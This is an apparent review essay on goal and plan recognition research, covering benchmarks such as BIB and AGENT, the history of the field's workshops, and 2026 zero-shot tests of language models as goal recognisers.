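| Steps observed | Passengers who have not turned yet | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
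| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 20% | 90% |
| 4 | 7% | 97% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% |

A recogniser can only guess where the remaining passengers are going, and more training would not help.

To compute the wcd, Keren and colleagues have a planner control two agents with different goals and give them a small discount for each step they take together. The discount is too small to make a detour worthwhile, so both agents still take shortest routes, but they stay together for as long as possible. The wcd is the number of steps they share. The researchers wanted to reduce it by changing the environment. In the airport hall, a barrier directly above the entrance forces passengers to turn at once, which cuts the wcd from 4 to 0 without making either gate further away.

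The 2014 measure assumes that agents never waste a step and that the recogniser sees every action. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) dropped the first assumption, and *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* dropped the second a year later. Designers can also use such measures for the opposite purpose, rearranging an environment to keep people's goals private, as *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) describes.

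If the main difficulty is that plans for different goals start with the same actions, every kind of recogniser should do badly early on and improve as it receives more actions. Chiari and colleagues found that both GRNet and the landmark method did much better with more of the actions, which fits this explanation. But GRNet's lead was largest when the two methods had the fewest actions, so the ambiguity did not affect it more than the landmark method.

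The limits in the table also depend on passengers choosing randomly among the shortest routes. If most international passengers walk up the middle and most domestic passengers keep to the left, a recogniser that has learned this pattern can beat those limits. Maynard and colleagues suspected that their networks outperformed a cost-based method by learning such patterns. Ambiguity therefore makes early goal recognition harder than labelling clips, but it does not explain why networks in particular made slow progress.

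### Behaviour alone does not determine the goal

An observer who knew exactly what Alice would do in every possible situation still could not work out what she wants without assuming something about how she chooses her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and asked whether a preference for simple explanations would solve the problem.

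They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward, which represents what the agent wants, and a "planner", which turns any reward into behaviour. Here the word covers all of the agent's reasoning, including her biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are compatible with Alice's behaviour if together they produce exactly that behaviour. When she makes coffee, all of these pairs are compatible:

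| What Alice wants | How she chooses her actions |
|---|---|
| Coffee | Fairly efficiently, with some bad habits |
| Nothing | She makes these movements whatever she wants |
| To make each of these movements for its own sake | She always picks the most rewarding next action |
| To avoid each of these movements | She always picks the least rewarding next action |
| To avoid coffee | She works against her wishes exactly as well as the Alice in the first row works for hers |

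More generally, any reward can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Watching Alice in more situations would not help, because such pairs exist for her behaviour in those situations too.

The first row may seem the sensible explanation and the others contrived, but choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, does not single it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Every compatible pair must contain enough information to reproduce Alice's behaviour. The pairs in the second, third and fourth rows contain hardly anything else, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The pair in the last row is about as simple as the one in the first, because it only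 reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner reverse it back.

These results hold for programming languages in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. The researchers also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the contrived ones. It has to specify Alice's biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number would change the price she would pay for chocolate and, separately, for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds, so behaviour alone evidently does not determine which explanation is sensible.

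Yet people routinely infer each other's goals, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they cannot have learned these from observing behaviour alone. Earlier recognisers also used assumptions like these, including Ramírez and Geffner's preference for more efficient plans.

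By this argument, a system will not learn people's goals just by observing more behaviour. But most networks trained to recognise goals also received the correct goal with each example. The people who supplied those labels had already made the necessary assumptions, asked the person what their goal was, or assigned the goal themselves. The theorem therefore explains why a recogniser needs assumptions or labels, but it does not imply that learning from labels is hard.

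### Subgoals can interleave

Suppose Alice makes coffee, juice and cereal, each in four steps that she must do in order. She can switch between them whenever she likes, for instance by pressing an orange while the coffee brews. Twelve steps have 12! possible orders, but only one of the 4! orders of each item's steps is allowed. The number of ways to make the breakfast is therefore

12! / (4! × 4! × 4!) = 34,650

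| Subgoals of four steps each | Possible orders |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 70 |
| 3 | 34,650 |
| 4 | 63,063,000 |

If each of the 52 people in the Breakfast dataset made these three items together once, they would demonstrate at most 52 orders, or 0.15% of the possible orders. Almost every order would therefore be unfamiliar to a network that had to learn each one separately.

If mixing tasks is an important reason for the lag, networks should do worse when people mix their tasks than when they finish one before starting the next. Min and colleagues' networks were much less accurate on the game that let players mix several quests, which fits this prediction, but that game also had more goals, which may explain some of the difference. A short memory would make the problem worse. The 2014 Crystal Island network received only five actions, so if a player divided her time evenly between three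 plans, it would receive fewer than two actions from each on average. Symbolic recognisers also had difficulty with mixed tasks, since PHATT had to keep many more explanations when plans overlapped.

But a large number of possible sequences does not by itself make an activity hard to learn. Language models can handle sentences nobody has written before because they do not have to learn each one separately. A recogniser can often ignore order. If Alice pours flakes into a bowl, she is probably making cereal, whether or not she has pressed the oranges yet. People also have routines, so a few of the 34,650 orders may account for most real breakfasts. Interleaving is therefore a serious obstacle only for a method that cannot learn the parts of an activity and recombine them.

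### Goals are not visible in the footage

A person who labels a Kinetics clip can watch ten seconds of video and check whether somebody is juggling. Nobody can check in the same way whether Alice went to the fridge for milk or for juice. Researchers have found several ways round this, each with a weakness:

| Source of the label | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assign the goal | The Linux corpus | People may act differently when the goal is not their own |
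| People act out a script | Charades | The behaviour is a performance |
| A game records what players achieve | Crystal Island | A player may achieve something by accident, or give up on what she wanted |
| People state their goals | The planning tool later added to Crystal Island | Planning aloud may change what people do |
| Observers judge the goal | Ratings of moving dots in mazes | The label records what the goal looked like |
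| A program generates behaviour from a goal | Maynard and colleagues' navigation paths | The label is certain, but the behaviour is not human |

The effort of labelling goals shows in the size of the datasets. The first version of Kinetics has about 670 times as many clips as the Linux corpus has labelled sequences. Networks succeeded first in video games and on plans generated by programs, where labels take almost no effort to produce. This is consistent with labels being the bottleneck, but games and generated plans also provide clean lists of actions instead of raw video, so it is not strong evidence that labels were the main obstacle.

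Labels are also easier to get for activities that succeed. If a video ends with Alice eating cereal, a researcher can easily label it "cereal", cut off the ending, and train a network on the opening. But this method leaves out mornings when she finds there is no milk and makes toast instead, which is when a helpful robot would most need to recognise her original goal.

A network can also learn from behaviour without goal labels, by predicting what an agent will do next. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained their "machine theory of mind" partly this way. A shortage of labels therefore slows training that depends on them but does not rule out learning.

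### New goals appear after training

People's goals, unlike the actions in Kinetics, have no fixed list. Ten items that Alice might want for breakfast can be combined into 1,023 breakfasts. A network with a separate output for each breakfast would need examples of all of them, and it would misclassify any breakfast that included an eleventh item.

The problem is older than deep networks. Mirsky and colleagues describe a recogniser that used an earlier machine learning method to identify American football plays in the video game Rush 2008. They say it was fast enough to make a difference during a game, but sum up its limitation as "New plays?"

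Plan libraries have the same weakness. Even a planning-based recogniser, which needs only a description to add a new goal, cannot identify a goal that is not on its list.

A fixed list of outputs was also a design choice. GRNet avoided it by scoring the facts that make up a goal. With one output for each of the ten breakfast items, such a network could represent all 1,023 combinations. But more flexible outputs are not enough by themselves. The network that Maynard and colleagues trained on many maps could output any square as the destination, but it still failed to predict the correct one early.

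### Expectations about agents in infants and networks

A network may learn how people usually behave without learning that they do so because they want something. If Alice always walks to the left-hand cupboard to get her mug, a network might learn "Alice walks left" rather than "Alice wants her mug". Both rules make the same predictions while the mug stays in that cupboard, but different ones if somebody moves it.

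Psychologists have tested this distinction on infants. In a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward, infants aged five and nine months repeatedly saw a hand reach for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. The experimenter then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, for the bear, than when it reached right for the ball. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, so they apparently expected the hand to reach for the ball wherever it was.

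*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned such experiments into a test for both infants and machines. Simple shapes move around a small maze seen from above. In each episode, eight short videos show how an agent behaves, and a final video ends in an expected or an unexpected way.

| Task | What the first eight videos show | Unexpected ending |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | An agent always goes to the same one of two objects, in about the same place | The objects have swapped places, and the agent goes to the old place |
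| Several agents | An agent always chooses the same object | The same agent, not a new one, chooses the other object |
| Blocked goal | An agent always chooses the same object | It chooses the other object although it can still reach the first |
| Efficient agent | An agent goes round a barrier to reach an object | The barrier has moved or gone, and the agent takes an inefficient route |
| Wasteful agent | An agent makes detours for no reason, or sensible ones round a barrier | The agent that had been efficient takes an inefficient route |
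| Tool use | An agent fetches a key to remove a barrier, then goes to an object | It fetches the key when the barrier is not in the way |

The researchers tested three networks inspired by Rabinowitz and colleagues' work. Two predicted the agent's next move, and the third predicted the next frame of the video. All three first trained on 28,000 practice episodes without unexpected endings. In 10,000 of these, an agent crossed the maze to a single object. In another 10,000, the agent was right beside two objects and repeatedly chose the same one. To pass the preference test, a network had to combine the two lessons and predict that the agent would cross the maze to its preferred object.

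A network passed an item if its prediction error was larger for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, so guessing would score 50%. The table also includes a Bayesian model from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) and infants' results from *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023).

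| Task | Three networks | Bayesian model | Did 11-month-olds react as predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26–48% | 99.7% | Yes |
| Several agents | 48–50% | 99.2% | No |
| Blocked goal | 74–82% | 99.7% | No |
| Efficient agent | 93–100% | 95–97% | Yes |
| Wasteful agent | 50–74% | 96.6% | No |
| Tool use | 67–80% | 98.5% | No |

On the preference task, the two recurrent networks usually predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of which one it had chosen before. The third network scored below chance because it had learned the object's usual place instead of the object, a mistake Woodward's infants did not make. Good scores on the tool task were also misleading because the networks predicted that the agent would head straight for the object, which is correct when no barrier is in the way. When a barrier blocked the object and the agent needed the key, they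 scored only 47% to 63%.

Stojnić and colleagues tested 58 infants on the benchmark over video calls and found the expected reactions on only two of the six tasks. The preference result was only just statistically significant, although a smaller first experiment had produced the same result. The videos may have caused some of the failures. For example, the infants had never used the key shown in them, and earlier studies had found that infants understand a tool better when it is familiar or they have tried it themselves.

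Even so, the networks failed differently from the infants. Their predictions favored efficient movement even more strongly than the infants' expectations did, but did not reflect that agents pursue objects rather than places. By one measure of fit, all three networks matched the infants' reactions less closely than a baseline with no surprise at any ending.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model succeeded because its design included goals. It assumes that each agent has preferences among objects and a level of efficiency, then uses inverse planning to estimate both from the first eight videos. The comparison with the networks overstates its advantage, because the model received the exact positions of everything in the maze while the networks worked from images. The model's near-perfect scores are good evidence that these assumptions are enough for the test, but not that a network could never learn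 them.

### The same question with perception removed

Another 2021 benchmark, *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues), allows a fairer comparison. It contains 8,400 three-dimensional animations of agents that jump over walls, climb ramps and cross gaps. The tests cover preferences, efficiency, hidden obstacles, and how much effort an agent will make to get something it wants. For instance, if an agent jumps while passing behind a screen, an observer should expect an obstacle there.

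To check the videos, the researchers first had 300 adults rate how surprising the endings were. The average rating was higher for the surprising ending in every pair, and individual adults were right 91% of the time. They then compared an extended version of Rabinowitz and colleagues' network with a program that combined inverse planning and a physics simulator. In the main comparison, both received the exact positions of all the objects, so neither had to interpret images.

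| What the test contained | Network | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| The same types of trial as in training | 90% | 96% |
| A type of trial left out of training | 65% | 94% |
| A whole scenario left out of training | 71% | 94% |

On familiar types of trial, the network was about as accurate as a single adult, but it partly relied on shortcuts. It got every preference trial right when the agent's less preferred object was harder to reach at the end, but scored only 57% and 67% in those where the two objects were equally easy to reach. It had apparently learned that agents avoid difficult obstacles, but not which objects they prefer.

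The network's most striking failure came in trials where the unexpected ending showed an agent passing through a wall. When the researchers left this type of trial out of training, the network ranked the endings correctly in only 5% of pairs. It nearly always rated passing through the wall as less surprising than taking a possible route.

This drop in accuracy is the clearest evidence that networks of the time learned regularities that did not carry over to new situations. The inputs were clean and the network was accurate on familiar trials, so neither poor vision nor a general inability to handle sequences explains the drop. But the inverse planner had built-in knowledge of planning and physics, which the network had to learn from fewer than 2,000 training trials. Shu and colleagues suggested that better designs or broader training might close the gap.

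Later work gives some support to that view. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (2022), Hein and Diepold tested a transformer, a newer type of network, on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. It matched infants' reactions more closely than the recurrent networks had, but it still made errors. In 2025, *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* cited the comparison between infants and recurrent networks as evidence of the limits of current neural networks. But those recurrent networks were small and designed in 2021, so the comparison is a poor guide to much larger models trained on far more varied data.

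### Limits of the problem and limits of the methods

The first actions in a sequence can fit several goals, and inferring the goal requires assumptions about how people choose. These difficulties limit adults, infants and planners as well as networks, and more computing power won't remove them. They give good reason to expect early goal recognition to be harder than labelling a Kinetics clip, which often takes only one frame. However, they don't explain well why networks fell behind, because a network can learn assumptions from labelled examples and use people's habits to resolve some of the ambiguity.

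The difficulty of interleaving comes partly from the problem itself and partly from the methods. Alice can order the steps of making breakfast in thousands of ways, which overwhelmed some symbolic recognisers too. How much this matters depends on whether a method can learn coffee and cereal separately and still recognise them when she makes both at once.

The shortage of labels, fixed lists of goals and reliance on shallow regularities were limits of the data and methods of the time. The evidence is strongest for shallow regularities, because *AGENT* measured the drop in accuracy directly while holding perception constant. The argument that a shortage of labels slowed learning is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Fixed lists matter least, because designers could replace them. Larger and more varied training data could have eased all three limits, but somebody had to collect it, and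 goal recognition had few researchers and few of the competitions that drove progress in video.

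## How the research community and its benchmarks affected progress

Deep learning researchers may have neglected goal recognition rather than tried it and failed. Logic dominated the published work. Rieffer-Champlin (2023), in *Team Plan Recognition*, counts 17 logic-based systems among the 21 plan recognition systems in a 2021 review, and suggests two causes. One is that the people who first posed the problem in the 1970s had logical tools, and their successors kept using them. The other is that logic-based methods worked better, because learned systems needed far more data and could handle only simple, specific problems.

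A small number of deep learning papers on goal and plan recognition could reflect researchers' habit of using other methods or poor results from neural networks. Only the habit would count as neglect, but the number of papers alone can't distinguish the two explanations, since researchers who try a network and fail often don't publish the failure. Some researchers did try deep learning. The papers listed on AAAI's *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition* page for a 2017 workshop include Min and colleagues' two-layer LSTM and Granada and colleagues' system for cooking videos, alongside work on parsing and planning.

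### One problem in six fields

Researchers in at least six fields worked on versions of the problem, mostly with different data and under different names.

| Field | What the recogniser observes | Common name for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Sentences | Plan recognition |
| User modelling | Commands and clicks | User modelling |
| Planning | Named actions | Goal recognition, or plan recognition as planning |
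| Computer vision | Video | Action recognition |
| Sensing | Readings from GPS and other sensors | Activity recognition |
| Cognitive science | Moving figures | Action understanding, or theory of mind |

Some researchers crossed these boundaries. In 2005 Kautz, who had built the logical theory of plan recognition, published a system with Liao and Fox that inferred a person's activities from GPS readings taken about once per second. It labelled each ten-metre stretch of the person's route through the day with an activity such as walking, sleeping or getting on a bus. Mirsky and colleagues classify this as activity recognition in their 2026 tutorial.

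Methods crossed less easily. Freedman and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition* (2019), complained that researchers discussed the three tasks at the same meetings but rarely considered how a method for one could help with another. They proposed a single definition for all three. A recognition problem is a tuple (KB, O, H), where KB is what the observer knows, O is the sequence of observations, and H is the list of possible answers. The tasks then differ in the question they answer:

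- Activity recognition asks what the agent is doing at the moment.
- Plan recognition asks what the agent is doing overall.
- Intent recognition asks why.

Freedman and Zilberstein connected these questions by tracing the process that leads from an agent's goal to its plan, its actions, and finally the sensor data. Each kind of recognition works backward through part of this process.

The definition gives a sensible picture of how the tasks fit together, but almost anything can serve as KB or H, so two recognisers can both satisfy it and have no test in common. It also did not settle the vocabulary. Freedman and Zilberstein used "intent recognition" for inferring goals, and seven years later the tutorial advised against using the term at all.

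### Workshops without a home conference

The main meeting place for these researchers began as a workshop called Modeling Others from Observations (MOO). In 2007 it became PAIR, and AAAI's *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR) 2007* page introduced it as "The Workshop Formerly Known as MOO". PAIR's 2014 page lists further meetings in 2009, 2010, 2011 and 2013.

*Plan, Activity and Intent Recognition* (Sukthankar, Goldman and colleagues, 2014) brought together work from user modelling, machine vision, robotics, language and machine learning. Its other editors were Geib, Pynadath and Bui, and the group included people who had developed PHATT, the highway grammars and the abstract hidden Markov model.

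PAIR seems to have met much less often after 2021. The tutorial's list of past events has a meeting every year from 2017 to 2021 and then none until Singapore in 2026, but it omits a workshop in 2023. The *PAIR* page (2023) of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS) announces that workshop for July 2023 in Prague, as part of the conference. According to ICAPS's *HAXP* page (2023), it merged with a workshop on planning systems that explain themselves to people, and the ICAPS programme (2023) lists the joint session on 10 July.

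Research continued during the gap, and goal recognition papers also appeared at the main conferences. AAAI published Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi's reinforcement learning method in 2022, and ICAPS published GRNet in 2023. But the organisers of the Prague workshop complained that the work was scattered across many journals and conferences and had no single conference of its own.

### The competition that never came

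In April 2011 researchers met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Plan Recognition* page (2011) lists 27 participants, including Kautz, Geffner and Chris Baker, the cognitive scientist behind the maze experiments. They had not agreed on what a plan recogniser should receive, what it should return or what made an answer good, which made it almost impossible to compare new work with old quantitatively. The organisers proposed a competition, but the participants thought it premature and preferred to build a shared collection of data.

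Two months later, the question came up again in Freiburg at GAPRec, the first workshop on goal, activity and plan recognition at ICAPS. The year before, nobody had presented any recognition work at ICAPS at all. Pattison, Long and Geib (2011), in *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Goal, Activity and Plan Recognition*, report that researchers each wrote their own test problems, and that major conferences were reluctant to accept papers without a rigorous comparison with earlier methods. The workshop agreed that a competition should happen soon, but not on how to run it:

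- Some wanted a standard format for problems. Others feared that it would shut out people who could not afford to convert their systems.
- A recogniser that uses a plan library needs different input from one that uses a planner, so the competition might need separate tracks.
- Entrants could predict the next action, the goal or the whole plan, but nobody had an agreed way to score a plan.
- Much of the research had military or private funding, and some groups might not be able to release their code.

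In a straw poll, five people said they would be interested in taking part. The International Planning Competition also began with five entrants, in 1998. As *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* recounts, Drew McDermott and the organising committee gave those entrants PDDL, a common language for describing problems, and well over a hundred problems in seven domains, one of which no entrant had seen. The second competition had 16 entrants, and by 2011 there were 27.

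Nobody appears to have held the plan recognition competition. In 2022, Mirsky, Galun and colleagues wrote in *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms Through Standard Plan Libraries* that the field still had no common testbed or standard representation for plan libraries. They created a standard representation and used it to compare PHATT with SBR, a recogniser from 2005 that stores the whole library as one graph and marks the parts that each observation could match. SBR was usually faster, while PHATT could express more. The comparison suggested a way to improve PHATT, and the improved version beat both original recognisers. Researchers could have made that comparison more than a decade earlier.

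Action recognition was easier to benchmark than plan recognition. With UCF101 or Kinetics, anyone could train a network on the same clips and compare a single percentage. Each clip is a file of pixels labelled with a word, so researchers did not first have to agree on how to represent knowledge. A plan recogniser needs a plan library or a domain model before it can run, and the choice of format favours some methods over others. However, networks could score well on UCF101 by recognising the scenery, so shared tests did not guarantee progress in recognising actions.

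### Plans written by planners

Researchers who used planners did eventually share test problems. Ramírez and Geffner supplied the first set, and Pereira and Meneguzzi released another in 2017. To make a problem, a researcher picks a goal, uses a planner to generate a plan for it, and keeps some or all of the plan's actions, typically 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100%. A noisy version also contains false observations. *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition* (2024) used 15 of the common domains.

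The problem is that similar planning programs generated nearly all the plans. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that these programs search forward from the starting state, guided by a rough estimate of the distance to the goal, and that the tests do not compare different plans for the same goal. People at GAPRec had already debated whether such plans could be a fair test.

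Abdelwahed and colleagues used a different planner, SymK, to find five plans for each goal in Ramírez and Geffner's set. They ran Pereira and colleagues' landmark-based recogniser on all five plans and varied how many it had to get right for the goal to count as recognised. The table gives the recogniser's precision, which they measured as the share of the goals it selected that were correct.

| Actions observed | At least one of five right | At least three right | All five right |
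|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

The recogniser's answer evidently depends a lot on which plan the agent follows, unless the recogniser sees most of the actions. Abdelwahed and colleagues also conclude that the old tests made the recogniser look better than it was, but the evidence for that is weaker, because any fallible recogniser does worse when it has to be right five times instead of once. One that was right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 44% of the time, whichever planner produced the plans.

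Five plans from SymK still come from a planner and lack people's habits and lapses. The same is true of the plans on which Chiari and colleagues trained and tested GRNet. Such tests particularly favour cost-based recognisers, which assume that the agent plans efficiently, because a program built to plan efficiently produced the behaviour.

### What counts as a right answer

Researchers used the same test problems but scored the results in different ways. Many papers count an answer as correct if the true goal ties for first place, and some recognisers can, by design, include more goals in the tie.

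In an example from Pereira and colleagues, an agent arranges lettered blocks to spell "red", "bed" or "sad". After two observed actions, the agent has achieved 60% of the landmarks for "red", 50% for "bed" and 45% for "sad". With a threshold of zero, their recogniser returns only "red". With a threshold of ten percentage points it also returns "bed", and with 20 it returns all three, so its answer always includes the correct word.

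*Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (2016) shows that accuracy scores can hide how hard a domain is. The landmark method and Ramírez and Geffner's method both had near-perfect accuracy in every domain, so the researchers also plotted how often each method returned the true goal against how often it returned false ones. The results for the blocks domain were scattered, which they took as a sign that the domain was hard.

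Pereira and colleagues proved that the true goal always scores highest when the record is complete and error-free, though other goals can tie with it. Both sides of the dispute have a point, since the evidence sometimes fits two goals equally well but a system may still have to act on one. Reporting spread alongside accuracy could satisfy both sides, and Freedman and Zilberstein describe a similar pair of measures.

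Even "accuracy" can be misleading. Abdelwahed and colleagues count every candidate goal that the recogniser correctly accepts or rejects. With 20 candidates, a recogniser that returns a single wrong goal still scores 90%, because it correctly rejects 18 of the others.

### Twenty assumptions

A careful reader can at least see differences in scoring, but papers often left other differences unstated. Masters and Vered looked for these and found 20 assumptions in work that infers goals from a domain model. The default was usually the simplest option. Unless a paper said otherwise, it assumed that the world changed only when the agent acted, that each action had a predictable result, and that the agent and the observer had the same model of the world. That last assumption lets a robot infer Alice's goal by working out which goal would lead it to act as she does. The method fails if Alice thinks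 there is milk in the fridge and the robot's model correctly shows none.

Some of the differences were easy to miss because researchers used the same terms in different senses. "Partial observability" could mean that each observation showed only part of the scene, or that whole actions were missing from the record. A "rational" agent might always follow an optimal plan, or only tend to prefer plans closer to optimal.

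Masters and Vered also tabulated which papers had dropped which default assumptions. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 paper kept almost all of them. Their 2010 paper allowed for inefficient agents, and later researchers added false observations, continuous movement and changing environments. Limitations that authors stated openly tended to get attention. For example, Keren and colleagues repeatedly noted that their work on redesigning environments required actions with predictable results, and in 2016 another group removed that requirement.

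In 2005, Baker and colleagues modelled agents who change their goals, but Masters and Vered found nobody else who had explicitly done so by 2021. Only two of the papers they examined dealt with surroundings that change by themselves. Removing one assumption at a time is a sound way to develop a method, but many assumptions fail at once in a real kitchen. A cook may change her mind while the camera is blocked and somebody else is emptying the fridge.

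### The case for small symbolic tests

Researchers had good reasons to work with small symbolic problems. When a planner generates a plan for a chosen goal, the correct goal is known, whereas a person's goal is often open to dispute. Artificial domains also let researchers change one property at a time. Mirsky, Galun and colleagues did this to find out which features of a plan library slow recognition.

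Another advantage of plan libraries is that their answers come with explanations. Mirsky, Galun and colleagues give the example of students using TinkerPlots, a program for teaching statistics, to estimate the probability that four shuffled cards will spell "ROSA". A recogniser can work out from a student's clicks that she has built a model of the cards but has not yet run it and plotted the results. A teacher can check that explanation and act on it. Building the recogniser requires someone who knows the ways to solve the problem, but no recordings of earlier students.

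These are good arguments for having such tests, but they don't justify having so few large tests based on people. Goal recognition had no shared dataset of human behaviour nearly as large as Kinetics, and to that extent the charge of neglect is fair.

Neglect is a less convincing explanation where data were easy to obtain. In Maynard and colleagues' navigation experiment, which had no shortage of data, the network meant to handle many maps still failed at early prediction. However, this was one modest network trained on 20 maps, so its failure is weak evidence of what a large effort could have achieved.

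## Language models as goal recognisers since 2022

Nobody built a dataset of human goals as large as Kinetics, but a language model can learn about goals without one. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. That text includes recipes, novels, manuals and requests for advice, which describe people's actions and often state the goals behind them.

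Predicting the next word can also depend on inferring a goal. Suppose a story reads, "The coffee tin was empty. Alice picked up her car keys and drove to the". A model is more likely to predict "shop" if it connects the keys with the empty tin. Wilensky's program PAM could make that connection only with hand-written knowledge of plans. Text also contains links that domain models leave out, such as the link between drinking beer and needing a toilet.

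Gusmão and colleagues expected goal recognition to suit language models better than planning. A planner must produce a whole sequence of possible actions, whereas a recogniser with a list of candidate goals only has to judge which one best fits actions that somebody else has chosen. However, a model might merely associate milk with cereal and keep naming cereal as the goal whatever Alice did next.

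### A test without training

Gusmão and colleagues tested four language models in May 2026 on problems from the shared collection that Pereira and Meneguzzi released in 2017. The test was zero-shot, meaning the models received no examples and no training for the task.

| Domain | What the agent does | Average candidate goals | Average actions in a full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | Stacks lettered blocks | 20.3 | 14.5 |
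| Campus | Goes about a student's day | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Driverlog | Delivers packages by truck | 7.1 | 21.7 |
| Dock-worker robots | Moves containers around a port | 7.3 | 51.9 |

Two of the models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, were commercial OpenAI products, and GPT-5.4 was the company's best model at the time. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B, were small models that anyone can download.

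The prompt, which is the text a model receives, contained the domain model, the objects and initial state, the candidate goals, and the observed actions in order. It asked the model to do three things:

1. Give every candidate a score between 0 and 1, so that the scores add up to one.
2. List the goal or goals with the highest score.
3. Explain the reasoning.

For comparison, the researchers ran Pereira and colleagues' landmark method, which ranks goals by the share of their necessary steps already done. The table gives each recogniser's accuracy in per cent across all four domains, with ties counted as correct.

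| Recogniser | 10% of actions | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45 | 59 | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 69 | 77 | 86 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 25 |

Qwen often returned an empty response or a stray phrase such as "You put x on table", so its scores mostly measure how often it answered at all.

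GPT-OSS's early lead over the landmark method is less impressive than it looks, because the model returned long lists of goals. The next table gives the average number of goals each recogniser returned, followed by its precision, which penalises long lists.

| Recogniser | 10% of actions | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 1.3 goals, 39% | 1.1 goals, 64% | 1.2 goals, 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.9 goals, 28% | 2.7 goals, 54% | 1.3 goals, 94% |
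| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 goals, 15% | 1.7 goals, 32% | 1.3 goals, 66% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 goals, 16% | 2.0 goals, 23% | 1.8 goals, 32% |

On average, the landmark method was more precise than GPT-OSS until both had the complete plan. It also took two to five seconds per problem, while GPT-OSS took between 26 seconds and more than three minutes on the researchers' own hardware.

The results for complete plans should be interpreted differently from the rest, because a recogniser that has every action can work out the final state and check which candidate goal that state satisfies, without guessing the agent's purpose. GPT-5.4's mistakes on complete plans were therefore failures to keep track of the blocks. In one case, it derived the wrong final stack of ten blocks.

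### Did the models ignore the evidence?

Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied on its general knowledge of which goals are likely and failed to integrate new evidence, since its accuracy was almost the same with the complete plan as with a tenth of it. But GPT-4o must have made some use of the evidence, because its lists of goals became shorter while its accuracy stayed level. In Blocks World, it returned 5.3 goals on average with a tenth of the plan and 2.0 with the complete plan. Shortening the list at random would have lowered its accuracy, since five goals picked at random from 20 candidates include the right one a quarter of the time, and two include it only a tenth of the time.

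Precision is a better measure here because the length of the list doesn't change the expected precision of random guessing, which is one divided by the number of candidates.

| Domain | Guessing | GPT-4o, 10% of actions | GPT-4o, 100% | GPT-5.4, 10% | GPT-5.4, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | About 5% | 14% | 26% | 12% | 60% |
| Driverlog | About 14% | 17% | 36% | 20% | 84% |
| Dock-worker robots | About 14% | 16% | 13% | 9% | 52% |

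So GPT-4o made a little use of the extra actions in the first two domains. With the dock-worker robots, it did no better than guessing even when it had the complete plan, so the researchers' conclusion holds there. The same reasoning explains why GPT-5.4's overall accuracy fell as the share of actions it was shown rose from 10% to 30%. Its lists shrank from 4.6 goals to 2.0, and its precision rose from 15% to 22%.

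The design of the prompt probably also held some models back. Gusmão and colleagues required the scores before the explanation so that the explanation could not influence them. But this control does not affect models that can write out their working before they begin the answer. GPT-OSS wrote between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens per problem on average, GPT-5.4 about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. A list of scores and a short explanation take roughly as many tokens as GPT-4o wrote, so GPT-OSS must have done most of its writing before it gave any scores, and GPT-5.4 probably wrote very little beforehand. That is a likely reason why a small, free model beat OpenAI's best. Extra writing was not sufficient, however, since Qwen wrote the most of all.

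*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests reasoning before answering more directly, using a synthetic problem with a known posterior. Google's Gemma-4-31B ranked the correct hypothesis first even without reasoning, but assigned the wrong probabilities to the hypotheses. With reasoning, it recovered the exact posterior. This suggests that GPT-5.4's scores, and therefore its ties, would improve if it could reason first. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5.4 would choose a different goal.

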